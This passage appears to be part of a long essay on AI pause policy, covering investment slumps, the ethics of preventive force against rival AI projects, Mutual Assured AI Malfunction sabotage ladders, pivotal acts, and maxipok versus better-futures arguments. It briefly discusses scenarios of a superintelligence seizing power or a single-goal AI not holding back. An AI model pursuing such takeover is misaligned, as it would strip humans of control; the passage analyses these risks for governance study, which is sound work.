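Some people would oppose a pause even if every country joined it. One of them, wolajacy, thinks a pause would end the surge of investment in AI because investors are easily scared. wolajacy expects an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, with only the gradual improvement of chips left to drive progress. wolajacy also considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone would eventually die without it.

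This account leaves out better algorithms, which explain much of Anthropic's recent progress. Research on algorithms also needs money for staff and experiments, so a slump would slow it but probably not stop it.

Suppose a pause cut the budget for the largest training runs to a tenth, and superintelligence needed a thousand times as much effective computing power as today's best models. Chips and algorithms together would have to improve 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. If the price of computing power halved every two years and algorithms stopped improving, this would take about 27 years. If better algorithms also halved the computing power needed every eight months, the estimate Carlsmith cites, it would take less than seven years.

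So even a severe slump would probably cause a long delay rather than a permanent loss. Grace compares the fear of never restarting to that of a person on fire who refuses to be put out in case they never get warm again. Whether a long delay is bad depends on one's moral view. In Bostrom's model, nearly half the people alive today would die within 27 years. But someone who wants a global pause to last for decades might welcome a slump, because it would make the pause easier to maintain.

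A pause might not end the AI boom. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause says that America and China would slow the training of new models while people kept using existing ones. Companies would still earn money from those. Investors who had bet on much better models would lose money, though, so funding would probably fall somewhat.

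The argument about investment is more worrying for a company that stops alone. The boom would continue without it, because investors could move their money to its rivals, and some of its researchers might follow. The company might then lack the money and researchers to resume, and Irving's plan depends on its being able to. Moving staff to product work would help by maintaining revenue. A pause of a month or two would probably do little harm, but in a year the company might lose its place among the leaders.

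## Can force be justified to stop a rival's project in advance?

If a rival refuses to join a pause, a government that thinks the rival's AI could kill everyone may consider stopping the project by force. The government could corrupt the software, cut off the power or bomb the data centres. In a 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban.

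### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means attacking an enemy who is about to attack, while prevention means attacking one who might become dangerous later, because waiting would make the fight harder. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz, 2002) quotes the US Defense Department's definitions of both. Under these definitions, a preemptive attack requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent, and a preventive war is one started in the belief that war is inevitable and that delay would be riskier.

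International law is much more tolerant of preemption, which responds to an imminent attack, than of prevention, which responds to a more distant threat. In 1837, British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that such an attack required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use his test. The UN Charter seems stricter, since it recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the raid unanimously.

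A preventive attack is also harder to justify ethically. It kills people because of what their government might do, and a frightened attacker is a poor judge of that. As Blitz points out, the attack may provoke the hostility that the attacker predicted. If the danger is years away, there is usually time to try something else.

Force against a country that is training a superintelligence would almost always be preventive, because the country is not attacking anyone. It may not intend any harm, and an accident with its AI could kill its own citizens too. That makes it harder to treat the country as an aggressor, but gives outsiders a better chance of persuading it to stop.

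### Russell's threat

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison for opposing the First World War, but after the Second he wanted to use America's monopoly on the atomic bomb to impose peace. In October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation with its own armed forces. If the Soviet Union had time to consider joining and still refused, he thought war would be justified, and he wrote that a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

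In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and America would eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. Russell then urged the countries that favoured international control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it allowed inspections. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, a letter to an American psychiatrist, Russell (1948) wrote that he did not expect the Soviets to yield without a war. He thought war would be worthwhile even though the Soviets might overrun Western Europe, which would then be "lost to civilization for centuries".

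That November, in a talk at Westminster School, Russell said he preferred a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb to either a war afterwards or surrender. One student in the audience remembered the talk as a call for a nuclear attack. Blitz argues that Russell was proposing only a conditional threat, meant to prevent war, because the Soviet Union could have avoided war by changing its policy. Russell denied for years that he had advocated preventive war, but when the BBC asked him about it in 1959, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The Spectator, 1996).

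Blitz is right about the condition, but it matters less than he suggests, because Russell's position was still fairly close to planning a war. Russell expected the threat to fail, and he told the BBC that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The United States never made the threat, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The case for attacking in 1950, as Time's *Background For War* set it out, was that America's effective superiority in atomic weapons would never be greater. NSC-68, a national security document from that April, rejected preventive war, warning that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards.

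Russell's forecasts were poor. In 1948 he listed six ways the conflict could end, and he judged a lasting division of the world unlikely and a Soviet return to capitalism highly improbable. The division lasted four decades, and then Soviet communism collapsed.

This doesn't settle whether his policy was wrong. If an early war would have caused a loss of 30 and a later one a loss of 100, fighting early was better only if the later war was more than 30% likely. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* cites one estimate that nuclear war between the superpowers was more likely than not, although other scholars think the danger was always very low. But the early war would also have had to prevent every later one. To do that, the victors would have had to permanently police a defeated Soviet Union and every other country capable of building a bomb.

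Bostrom discusses the same period in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. America could have used its nuclear monopoly to destroy any rival programme, or to bargain for a strong world government. The Baruch Plan was a version of the second, more benign approach, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. Bostrom uses the case to ask whether a superintelligence with a similar lead would hold back, without concluding that America should have attacked. He thinks a superintelligence would be less likely to hold back than a government, because moral limits, uncertainty and internal disagreements often restrain governments but might not restrain an AI pursuing a single goal.

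### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a more general reason for wanting the power to stop dangerous projects. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people have no way to undo an invention.

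Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail, because other physicists would make the same discovery. Deterrence would fail too, because a few people would destroy a city whatever the punishment. If one person in a million were willing, that would be about 8,000 people today.

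The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably stop states, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

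If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would need preventive policing to survive, watching everyone closely enough to intercept attacks during preparation. Bostrom imagines people wearing cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. Other dangerous technologies would tempt governments or companies instead of lone killers. For example, in a race to superintelligence, the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or let a less careful rival overtake it. Watching citizens would not solve that problem, so he thinks it would take global governance strong enough to restrain states. By this argument, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency.

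Bostrom also doubts that people can wait to act until they see the black ball. A surveillance system would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and would carry a risk even if nobody intended to use it that way.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says he has not shown that more surveillance or global governance would be desirable overall. He also suggests starting with narrower measures, such as letting only a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA.

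The main objection is that preventive measures could do as much harm as the danger they are meant to prevent. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government might never allow experiments that could reveal a better system. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and stresses the downsides of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's best reply is that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a much worse one from being built in a panic. That is possible, but a government could use the same argument to justify almost any new power.

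### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think states can restrain one another without a world government. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, and keeping it might let the state dominate everyone else. Rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. If every state expects sabotage, none gains by racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

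One proposed escalation ladder begins with espionage. A state might next use hackers or insiders to secretly corrupt a rival's training data or models. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and after that bomb the building. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

This is stable only if states can see what their rivals are building and can still sabotage it. They also need to explain the escalation ladder to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. The proposal would also place data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

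Under MAIM, states threaten to attack before any harm has occurred, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that states would "preemptively sabotage" threatening projects, but in the legal sense this is usually prevention rather than preemption.

States may find it hard to see enough of what a rival's AI project is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. They accept that visibility is probably high now, because training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips. But spies who can count the chips in a data centre may still not know what the company is using them for.

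The red line is also unclear. A nuclear test is a distinct event, whereas AI improves in many small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. States could forbid what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without people, but it is hard to tell how close a company is to one. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's work. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know much less.

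A state may also have very little time to act. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a small lead could grow rapidly once AI automates AI research, and the leader could then interfere with its rivals' projects. In Gan's scenario, most of the danger comes in the last three months, so a government that took three months to detect the project and agree on a response would miss most of its chance to help. It could act earlier, but with weaker evidence.

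Sabotage could lead to war. Barnett and Scher rate that risk as high in a world of mutual sabotage, although they think losing control of AI would be less likely there than if the United States raced ahead. Threats can also backfire. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan warned that they could leave the Soviet government unable to yield, even if yielding was sensible.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. If so, some risk of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and measures that make that risk more predictable are worthwhile. This is a good argument for hotlines, inspections and agreed red lines, but a weaker one for building better means of sabotage, which could make both sides more nervous.

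By November 2026, Hendrycks was calling for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow models such as those that predict protein structure. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reports that Hendrycks had once favoured narrow technical rules but said companies had blocked them for years. On a panel with Hendrycks, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that enforcing a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

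That claim seems exaggerated for now, since inspectors would have to watch large data centres, not everyone's home. It could become true if the pause lasted. If algorithms kept improving at the rate Carlsmith cites, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about three chips ten years from now.

### One actor to stop all the others

Yudkowsky and others use the term "pivotal act" for a single action that greatly improves humanity's chances, usually by using advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that melts all the world's graphics processors, though he says this is not what he would propose. Proponents argue that it doesn't help much if one careful developer builds a safe AI and leaves everyone else alone, because a careless developer will soon build an unsafe one.

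In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a company planning to shut down everyone else's projects by force gives other companies and governments reason to distrust it, which makes racing and conflict more likely. Its own staff may also disagree bitterly about when to act. Critch would rather have many institutions, including governments, restrain such projects by legitimate means.

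The race model of Roussel and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a winner's plan to disarm the loser could matter. If the plan reduced the loser's payoff in their main example from 0 to −0.5, a mutual pause would be stable only if the loss from a catastrophe were above about 2.9, rather than 1.6, so some countries that would have paused together would race.

A defender of pivotal acts can reply that rivals are already racing. That weakens Critch's objection, but rivals who learned of the plan could still attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think that a US government project to monopolise superintelligence would invite Chinese sabotage.

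The plan would also have to work. Barnett and Scher list seven things an American project would need to do, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, controlling its AI, turning the AI into a decisive advantage and avoiding a power grab at home. If each is 80% likely given the others, the chance of managing all seven is 21%.

### A test for using force

Whether force is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the rival project is, how much of that danger force would remove, how likely it is to start a war, and what people lose by waiting. Let p be the chance that the project causes a catastrophe if nobody interferes, s the share of this danger that force would remove on average, and w the chance that force starts a major war. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and a war a loss of 30, force is better than doing nothing only if:

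100 × p × s > 30 × w + c

Here c stands for other harm, such as deaths from the attack and the precedent it sets. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Action | s | w | c | Force is worthwhile if p is above | The same, if a war is a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% | 2% | 0.5 | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Air strike | 40% | 30% | 2 | 27.5% | 50% |

Someone who puts the danger at 10% could therefore support covert sabotage but should oppose an air strike. Someone who shares Irving's estimate of 50% might support both if a war would be a loss of 30.

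Supporters of force are most likely to overestimate s, the share of the danger a strike removes, because stopping one project does not stop AI. A strike with an 80% chance of delaying superintelligence by a year removes 40% of the danger only if the risk halves during that year. If the risk falls by just 10%, s is 8%, and the air strike does more harm than good even if catastrophe is otherwise certain. An attack can also increase the danger. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's raid led Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons programme, to start one in secret.

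Force also has to be better than trying talks first. With p at 50%, the expected loss is 50 if nobody acts and 41 after an air strike. If talks would use up the only chance to strike, they are still better if they have more than an 18% chance of removing the danger. With p at 30%, a chance of just over 3% is enough. If a strike would work equally well later, talks are worth trying first, however unlikely they are to succeed. The case for attacking now therefore needs good evidence that the opportunity to strike is about to disappear.

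A threat can be justified when an attack is not, as the philosopher R. M. Hare argued. With p at 10%, an air strike raises the expected loss from 10 to 17. But threatening one would lower the expected loss below 10 if the rival were more than about 41% likely to give in and end the danger. This includes the loss from carrying out the threat if the rival refuses. Russell thought the Soviet Union would refuse.

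Even a sound test is dangerous if any one government can apply it alone, because the government with the most alarming estimate will act first. Bostrom calls a similar problem the unilateralist's curse. If five states could each attack, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it should, the chance of at least one unjustified attack would be 41%. If a majority of the five had to agree, the chance would be less than 1%. If the danger were real and each state had a 70% chance of recognising it, a majority would still approve an attack 84% of the time. However, states that rely on the same faulty intelligence would make the same mistakes, so requiring a majority would offer less protection than these figures suggest.

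## Does avoiding catastrophe count as success?

People who propose pauses, treaties or air strikes want to prevent a catastrophe, so the simplest way to judge an intervention is by whether a catastrophe occurs. By this standard, if a government delayed superintelligence for 20 years and no disaster happened, its policy worked.

Most people could accept avoiding catastrophe as the standard for success, but it leaves out some of what they care about. A war that killed a million people would count as a failure even if humanity recovered completely, while a slow, permanent decline would count as a success because it would involve no single catastrophic event.

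### Catastrophes without an event

Bostrom's maxipok sets a different standard by counting any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe as an "OK outcome". In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), he defines four kinds of existential catastrophe in terms of technological maturity, a state in which people can produce goods and control nature about as well as is feasible.

| Kind | What happens |
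|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches it |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches it, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good |

A civilisation can stagnate or settle into a bad form without any single moment when things went wrong. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a superintelligence that takes power from humanity but keeps some people alive, much as people conserve giant pandas. MacAskill also points out that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk. A 20% existential risk doesn't mean an 80% chance of survival, because humanity could survive some existential catastrophes.

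Bostrom called maxipok "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" and accepted that other things matter morally. He proposed it as a guide to priorities. Few people devote much effort to helping humanity as a whole, and he thought this effort would do far more good if it went towards reducing the risk of existential catastrophe than if it were spread over many good causes.

Under maxipok, whether a decision was good also depends on the odds, not the outcome. A government that needlessly took a 50% risk of catastrophe acted badly even if everyone survived. Cutting that risk to 10% would have been a good decision even if the catastrophe then happened.

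### How a pause could become permanent

If success only means avoiding disaster, every year without one under a permanent ban on superintelligence would count as a success. But by Bostrom's standard, the ban itself could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity might never reach technological maturity.

Bostrom describes how people might reach this outcome without choosing it, by repeated postponement, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose people give anything that isn't happening today half its weight. A launch brings a danger that they count as a loss of 10 on the day, and benefits of 15 later. When they plan the launch a year ahead, they compare a loss of 5 with a gain of 7.5 and decide to go ahead. When the day comes, the loss counts as 10 and the gain still counts as 7.5, so they postpone the launch for another year, and do the same again when that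 year is up.

This could also happen among people who are consistent, if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Suppose safety research stalls when the launch risk is 40%. In Bostrom's model with a 3% discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, someone who can expect to live 40 more years should accept a risk of up to 44%, while someone who can expect 60 more should accept only 34%. If everyone in charge belongs to the second group, they will refuse to launch. Each of them would come to favour launching as they aged, but by then someone younger would have taken over.

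Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless a single power or an international body controlled the timing. He also thinks a moratorium would be less likely to last too long if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if a mass movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

For someone who follows maxipok, though, a ban is a disaster only if it is permanent. "Astronomical Waste" implies that a ban ending after a century would take away very little of humanity's future. For people alive today, even a 50-year ban would be close to permanent, since about 71% of them would die before it ended in Bostrom's model. A long ban is therefore much more likely to fail existing people than to ruin humanity's prospects.

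One remedy is to make a pause expire unless governments renew it. MacAskill and Assadi suggest such clauses for major international laws. If a pause needed renewal every five years and each renewal was 90% likely, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten renewals. However, the same clause could end a pause that people still needed.

### Preventing extinction at too high a price

MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok as the sole priority even for people who care mainly about the distant future. They imagine a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable.

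If the future without a world government is worth 100, its expected value is 99, because there is a 1% chance of losing it. With a world government, it is worth 95. MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts:

Change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. The world government adds 1 by increasing safety (0.01 × 100) and subtracts 5 by making the future worse (1 × −5). Someone who followed maxipok strictly would count only the gain.

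The example depends on the risk being small. If it were above 5%, the world government would be worthwhile. Many people think AI is much more dangerous than that. An intervention that cut the risk from 20% to 10% would be worthwhile unless it made the future more than 11% worse. So people can accept this argument and still support strict controls on AI, but they have to count the lasting harm those controls might do.

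### Are most futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because preventing existential catastrophe would then be the only way to make much difference. MacAskill and Assadi call this view of possible futures Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually improve until they were close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change their mind. More ordinary societies could also survive for a very long time with mistaken values.

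Another argument is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. Many people would find it hard to believe that any future could be vastly better than one in which a hundred billion happy, free people live on an unspoilt Earth. If they are right, humanity might lose little from even a permanent ban on superintelligence, provided that people could build such a world without it. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi point out that on this view, a tiny chance of suffering on a cosmic scale could make humanity's survival bad on average, so the argument does not support maxipok.

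The remaining argument, on the opposite side, is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so a future that fell short of it would be almost worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But as a stimulus grows steadily, people perceive each increase as smaller, which suggests that very intense experiences may not be so far above ordinary ones. Neither finding is much of a guide to what minds in the distant future could feel.

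MacAskill and Assadi's best objection applies even if the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good. Groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. If a group that used resources well controlled 40% of all resources instead of 30%, the future could be about a third better without anyone having prevented a catastrophe. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, their forum summary, replied that the differences between a vast number of groups would average out, and that people today could hardly affect the average. Preventing extinction before the division would then matter most. The objection is therefore much stronger if there are only a few large groups.

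### Will the effects last?

An improvement in values or institutions matters for the distant future only if it persists. MacAskill and Assadi think lasting entrenchment, which they call lock-in, is at least as likely this century as extinction. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly and check its goals against stored backups. Groups that settled other star systems might also be able to defend them against much stronger attackers, so the first division of territory could last.

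A commenter doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed, because it would keep learning about the world and new evidence could change how it understood the concepts in which its goals were written. Nobody can test this over millions of years. But maxipok has a problem even if every political system eventually fades. If only the end of civilisation is permanent, people should only try to keep some civilisation going. An AI that killed everyone could build its own civilisation, so on this view preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority.

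### What mediocre futures cost

MacAskill gives a numerical example of the argument in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025). Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the future would then be only 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the maximum (0.8 × 0.1).

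| Change | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Remove all risk of catastrophe | 1.0 × 0.1 = 10% | 2 points |
| Make every surviving future the best possible | 0.8 × 1.0 = 80% | 72 points |

By this measure, mediocre futures cost 36 times as much as catastrophe. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of the future given survival, the ratio is:

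S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

The ratio is 1 when S and F are equal, and almost 10,000 when S is 99% and F is 1%. So the ratio depends almost entirely on a guess about how the best future, which nobody can describe, compares with an average future in which we survive.

The future in this example also falls 92 points short of the best, but the two gains add up to only 74. The remaining 18 points require both survival and an excellent future. If people had already made surviving futures as good as possible, removing the risk of catastrophe would be worth 20 points instead of 2. Better futures make survival more valuable, which is a reason to work on both.

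MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that improving the long-term future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. In his example, the two would be equally worthwhile even if removing any given share of the loss were 36 times as hard for the long-term future. But nobody knows how hard it is. He suggests reducing the risk that a few people seize power, making advanced AI controllable and giving it good values, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He concludes only that this work is roughly as important as work on survival.

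He adds that a world that needs a last-minute rescue is probably badly run, so its future may be worse than average. If the value of surviving futures in such worlds were 5%, removing the risk of catastrophe would gain only 1 point.

The calculation leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, calls a similar omission in a related model a major mistake, because humanity could easily create such futures. MacAskill says people should take the risk of enormous suffering seriously, but the series is mainly about making good futures better. If bad futures are likely enough, preventing them could matter more than either of the gains in his example.

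### Defending the rule of thumb

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that it is useful if people who follow it usually do better than they would with another rule. The example of an imaginary world government shows that maxipok can give a wrong answer, which Bostrom never denied. The commenter complained that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that people would do better by pursuing the broader goals the paper proposes. This complaint seems right, although MacAskill and Assadi had good reason to criticise people who treat maxipok as a complete account of what matters.

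The same commenter suggested that most lasting mistakes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, those mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, and someone following maxipok would already try to prevent them. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how large a loss must be to count as "drastic". In MacAskill's example, the average surviving future has 10% of the possible value, so Bostrom might well call many of those futures existential catastrophes.

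Another commenter argued that maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that could end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should shape the future. Someone who tried to settle those questions without agreement might end up planning a pivotal act. This is a strong practical argument for basing a treaty on avoiding catastrophe, whatever the signatories think a good future would be.

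Solving alignment would not guarantee a good future. Alignment means that an AI pursues its developers' goals, and those goals could be bad, for example if the developer were a dictator. Some people nevertheless think the choice between survival and a better future hardly arises with AI. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* expected that solving alignment would probably bring a nearly ideal future and that failing would kill everyone.

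### Sixty per cent or thirty

Estimates by Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who wants slower development, show how much the definition of success matters. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas gives a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse. He gives another 30% to futures with some good things but, say, less than 5% of the value of a truly great one. He calls these figures "very approximate vibes" that change from day to day.

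The probability of success is 60% if success means avoiding an outcome as bad as extinction, and 30% if it also means avoiding a future that falls far short of what was possible.

The definition of success also changes which interventions look best. Suppose a great future is worth 100, a disappointing one 5 and a disaster 0. Reducing the chance of disaster from 40% to 30% would gain 5.25 in expected value if half of the futures saved from disaster were great and half were disappointing, but only 0.5 if they were all disappointing. An intervention that left the chance of disaster unchanged but shifted ten percentage points of probability from disappointing futures to great ones would gain 9.5, yet it would count as achieving nothing if success meant only avoiding catastrophe.

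### Policy goals beyond survival

Bostrom and colleagues propose a much broader set of goals for governments that expect superintelligence. They group them under four headings.

| Heading | Main goals | How people could avoid extinction and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence, soon enough to benefit people alive today; emergency measures if coordination fails; little chaos | Progress is so slow that hardly anyone alive today benefits |
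| Allocation | A share for everyone exposed to the risk; some resources for many different values; no needless upheaval in wealth and power | A few owners keep almost all the gains |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds; limits on how fast new beings multiply | Companies create and mistreat billions of conscious AIs |
| Process | Wise and technically informed decisions; the ability to act quickly or slow AI down; adaptable rules | Extremely persuasive AI talks people into giving up their rights |

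The allocation goals rest partly on fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger of a launch, so she should also share the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, 5% of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. In such a rich world, ensuring that the people in control were not completely selfish would matter more than small differences in their generosity.

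The list of goals sets no threshold for success. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how to weigh one goal against another, because they want people with different politics to be able to use the list. They argue that each goal deserves more weight during the transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times. The goals can also conflict. For example, a government might need exceptional powers to prevent a catastrophe, but those powers could lead to the concentration of power it should avoid.

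If we judge success by process, the ability to slow AI down is an achievement even if nobody ever uses it. Someone who looked only at whether a catastrophe happened couldn't tell a government with this ability from one that was just lucky.

### Risk that stays low

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes a goal he calls existential security, in which existential risk is low and stays low, so a single narrow escape isn't enough. *Summary*, the account of David Thorstad's work, explains that in a simple model, removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth at most one century of humanity's future.

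Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity would then get through four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from only the first century would raise the average to five, while reducing the risk to 1% in every century would raise it to 99.

Even a 1% risk per century would eventually be too much, because it would give humanity only a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years. For humanity to have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, the risk has to keep falling. If the risk started at 10% and halved every century, that chance would be 81%.

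A pause alone does not provide this kind of security, because other dangers would continue and the pause would become harder to enforce. A superintelligence might provide security, but only if it removed those dangers and people could keep it under control.

Humanity could achieve existential security and still be stuck with a mediocre future. MacAskill's preferred goal, which he calls viatopia, also requires that many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make major decisions after careful reflection. He thinks committing to a particular utopia now would be a great mistake, because people know so little about what the best futures would be like. It is hard to tell when a society has reached viatopia, but a government could at least avoid decisions that its successors could not reverse.

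### How the definition changes the timing

Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, that this risk falls by 10% a year, and that other dangers add a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each year until launch. In the simple model of humanity's long-term survival, the best wait is 7.9 years.

An official who had to avoid catastrophe only during a five-year term would never launch, because doing nothing would give a 95% chance of success and launching at the end of the term would give 84%. The next official would make the same choice. After ten such terms, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would be only 61%, compared with 84% if somebody had launched in the eighth year. Judging each government by whether a disaster happens while it is in office can lead to a ban that nobody intended and to more danger overall.

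Other definitions of success lead to different launch dates. The best time to launch is when the launch risk falls to c/(c + r), where r is the rate at which that risk declines and c is the total yearly loss from waiting. Any chance that the pause becomes permanent adds to c. If waiting improves the long-term future, for example by giving people time to build better institutions, c is smaller. The table's figures for these effects are only illustrative.

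| What counts as success | Effect of delay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| No existential catastrophe | A pause never becomes permanent | 7.9 years |
| No existential catastrophe | 1% chance each year that the pause becomes permanent | 2.1 years |
| The best future on average | The future gets 0.5% better for each year of delay | 14.1 years |
| The best future on average | The future gets 0.5% worse for each year of delay | 4.5 years |
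| Existential security | A successful launch is 50% likely to bring security before year 10 and 90% likely afterwards | 10 years |
| A long future for humanity and long lives for people alive today, valued equally | A pause never becomes permanent | 3.5 years |

The last row covers only one conflict among Bostrom and colleagues' goals, the one between humanity's future and benefits for people alive today. Concern for fairness could lengthen the wait if governments needed time to agree on how to share the gains.

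For people who worry about lock-in, earlier events may matter more than the launch. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who takes power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty. If AGI arrives in those twenty years, the dictator can use it to stay in power indefinitely. A pause just before the launch would come too late to prevent this and would give the dictator more time to prepare.

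## How could anyone tell that an intervention had worked?

Suppose governments pause AI development for two years and no catastrophe happens. The pause may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent, and people at the time could not easily tell which. The same problem arises under any definition of success.

If an intervention worked, many people would conclude that there had been nothing to prevent. This is the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation keeps the harm from a disaster small and so looks unnecessary. People can lose credibility whether or not others heed their warnings. After a successful pause, a government might find it harder to win support for another.

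The paradox is weaker when people can measure whether a precaution is reducing a cause of the disaster. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists could then track the decline in chlorine in the upper atmosphere, so they did not have to infer success from the absence of harm.

### The year 2000 problem

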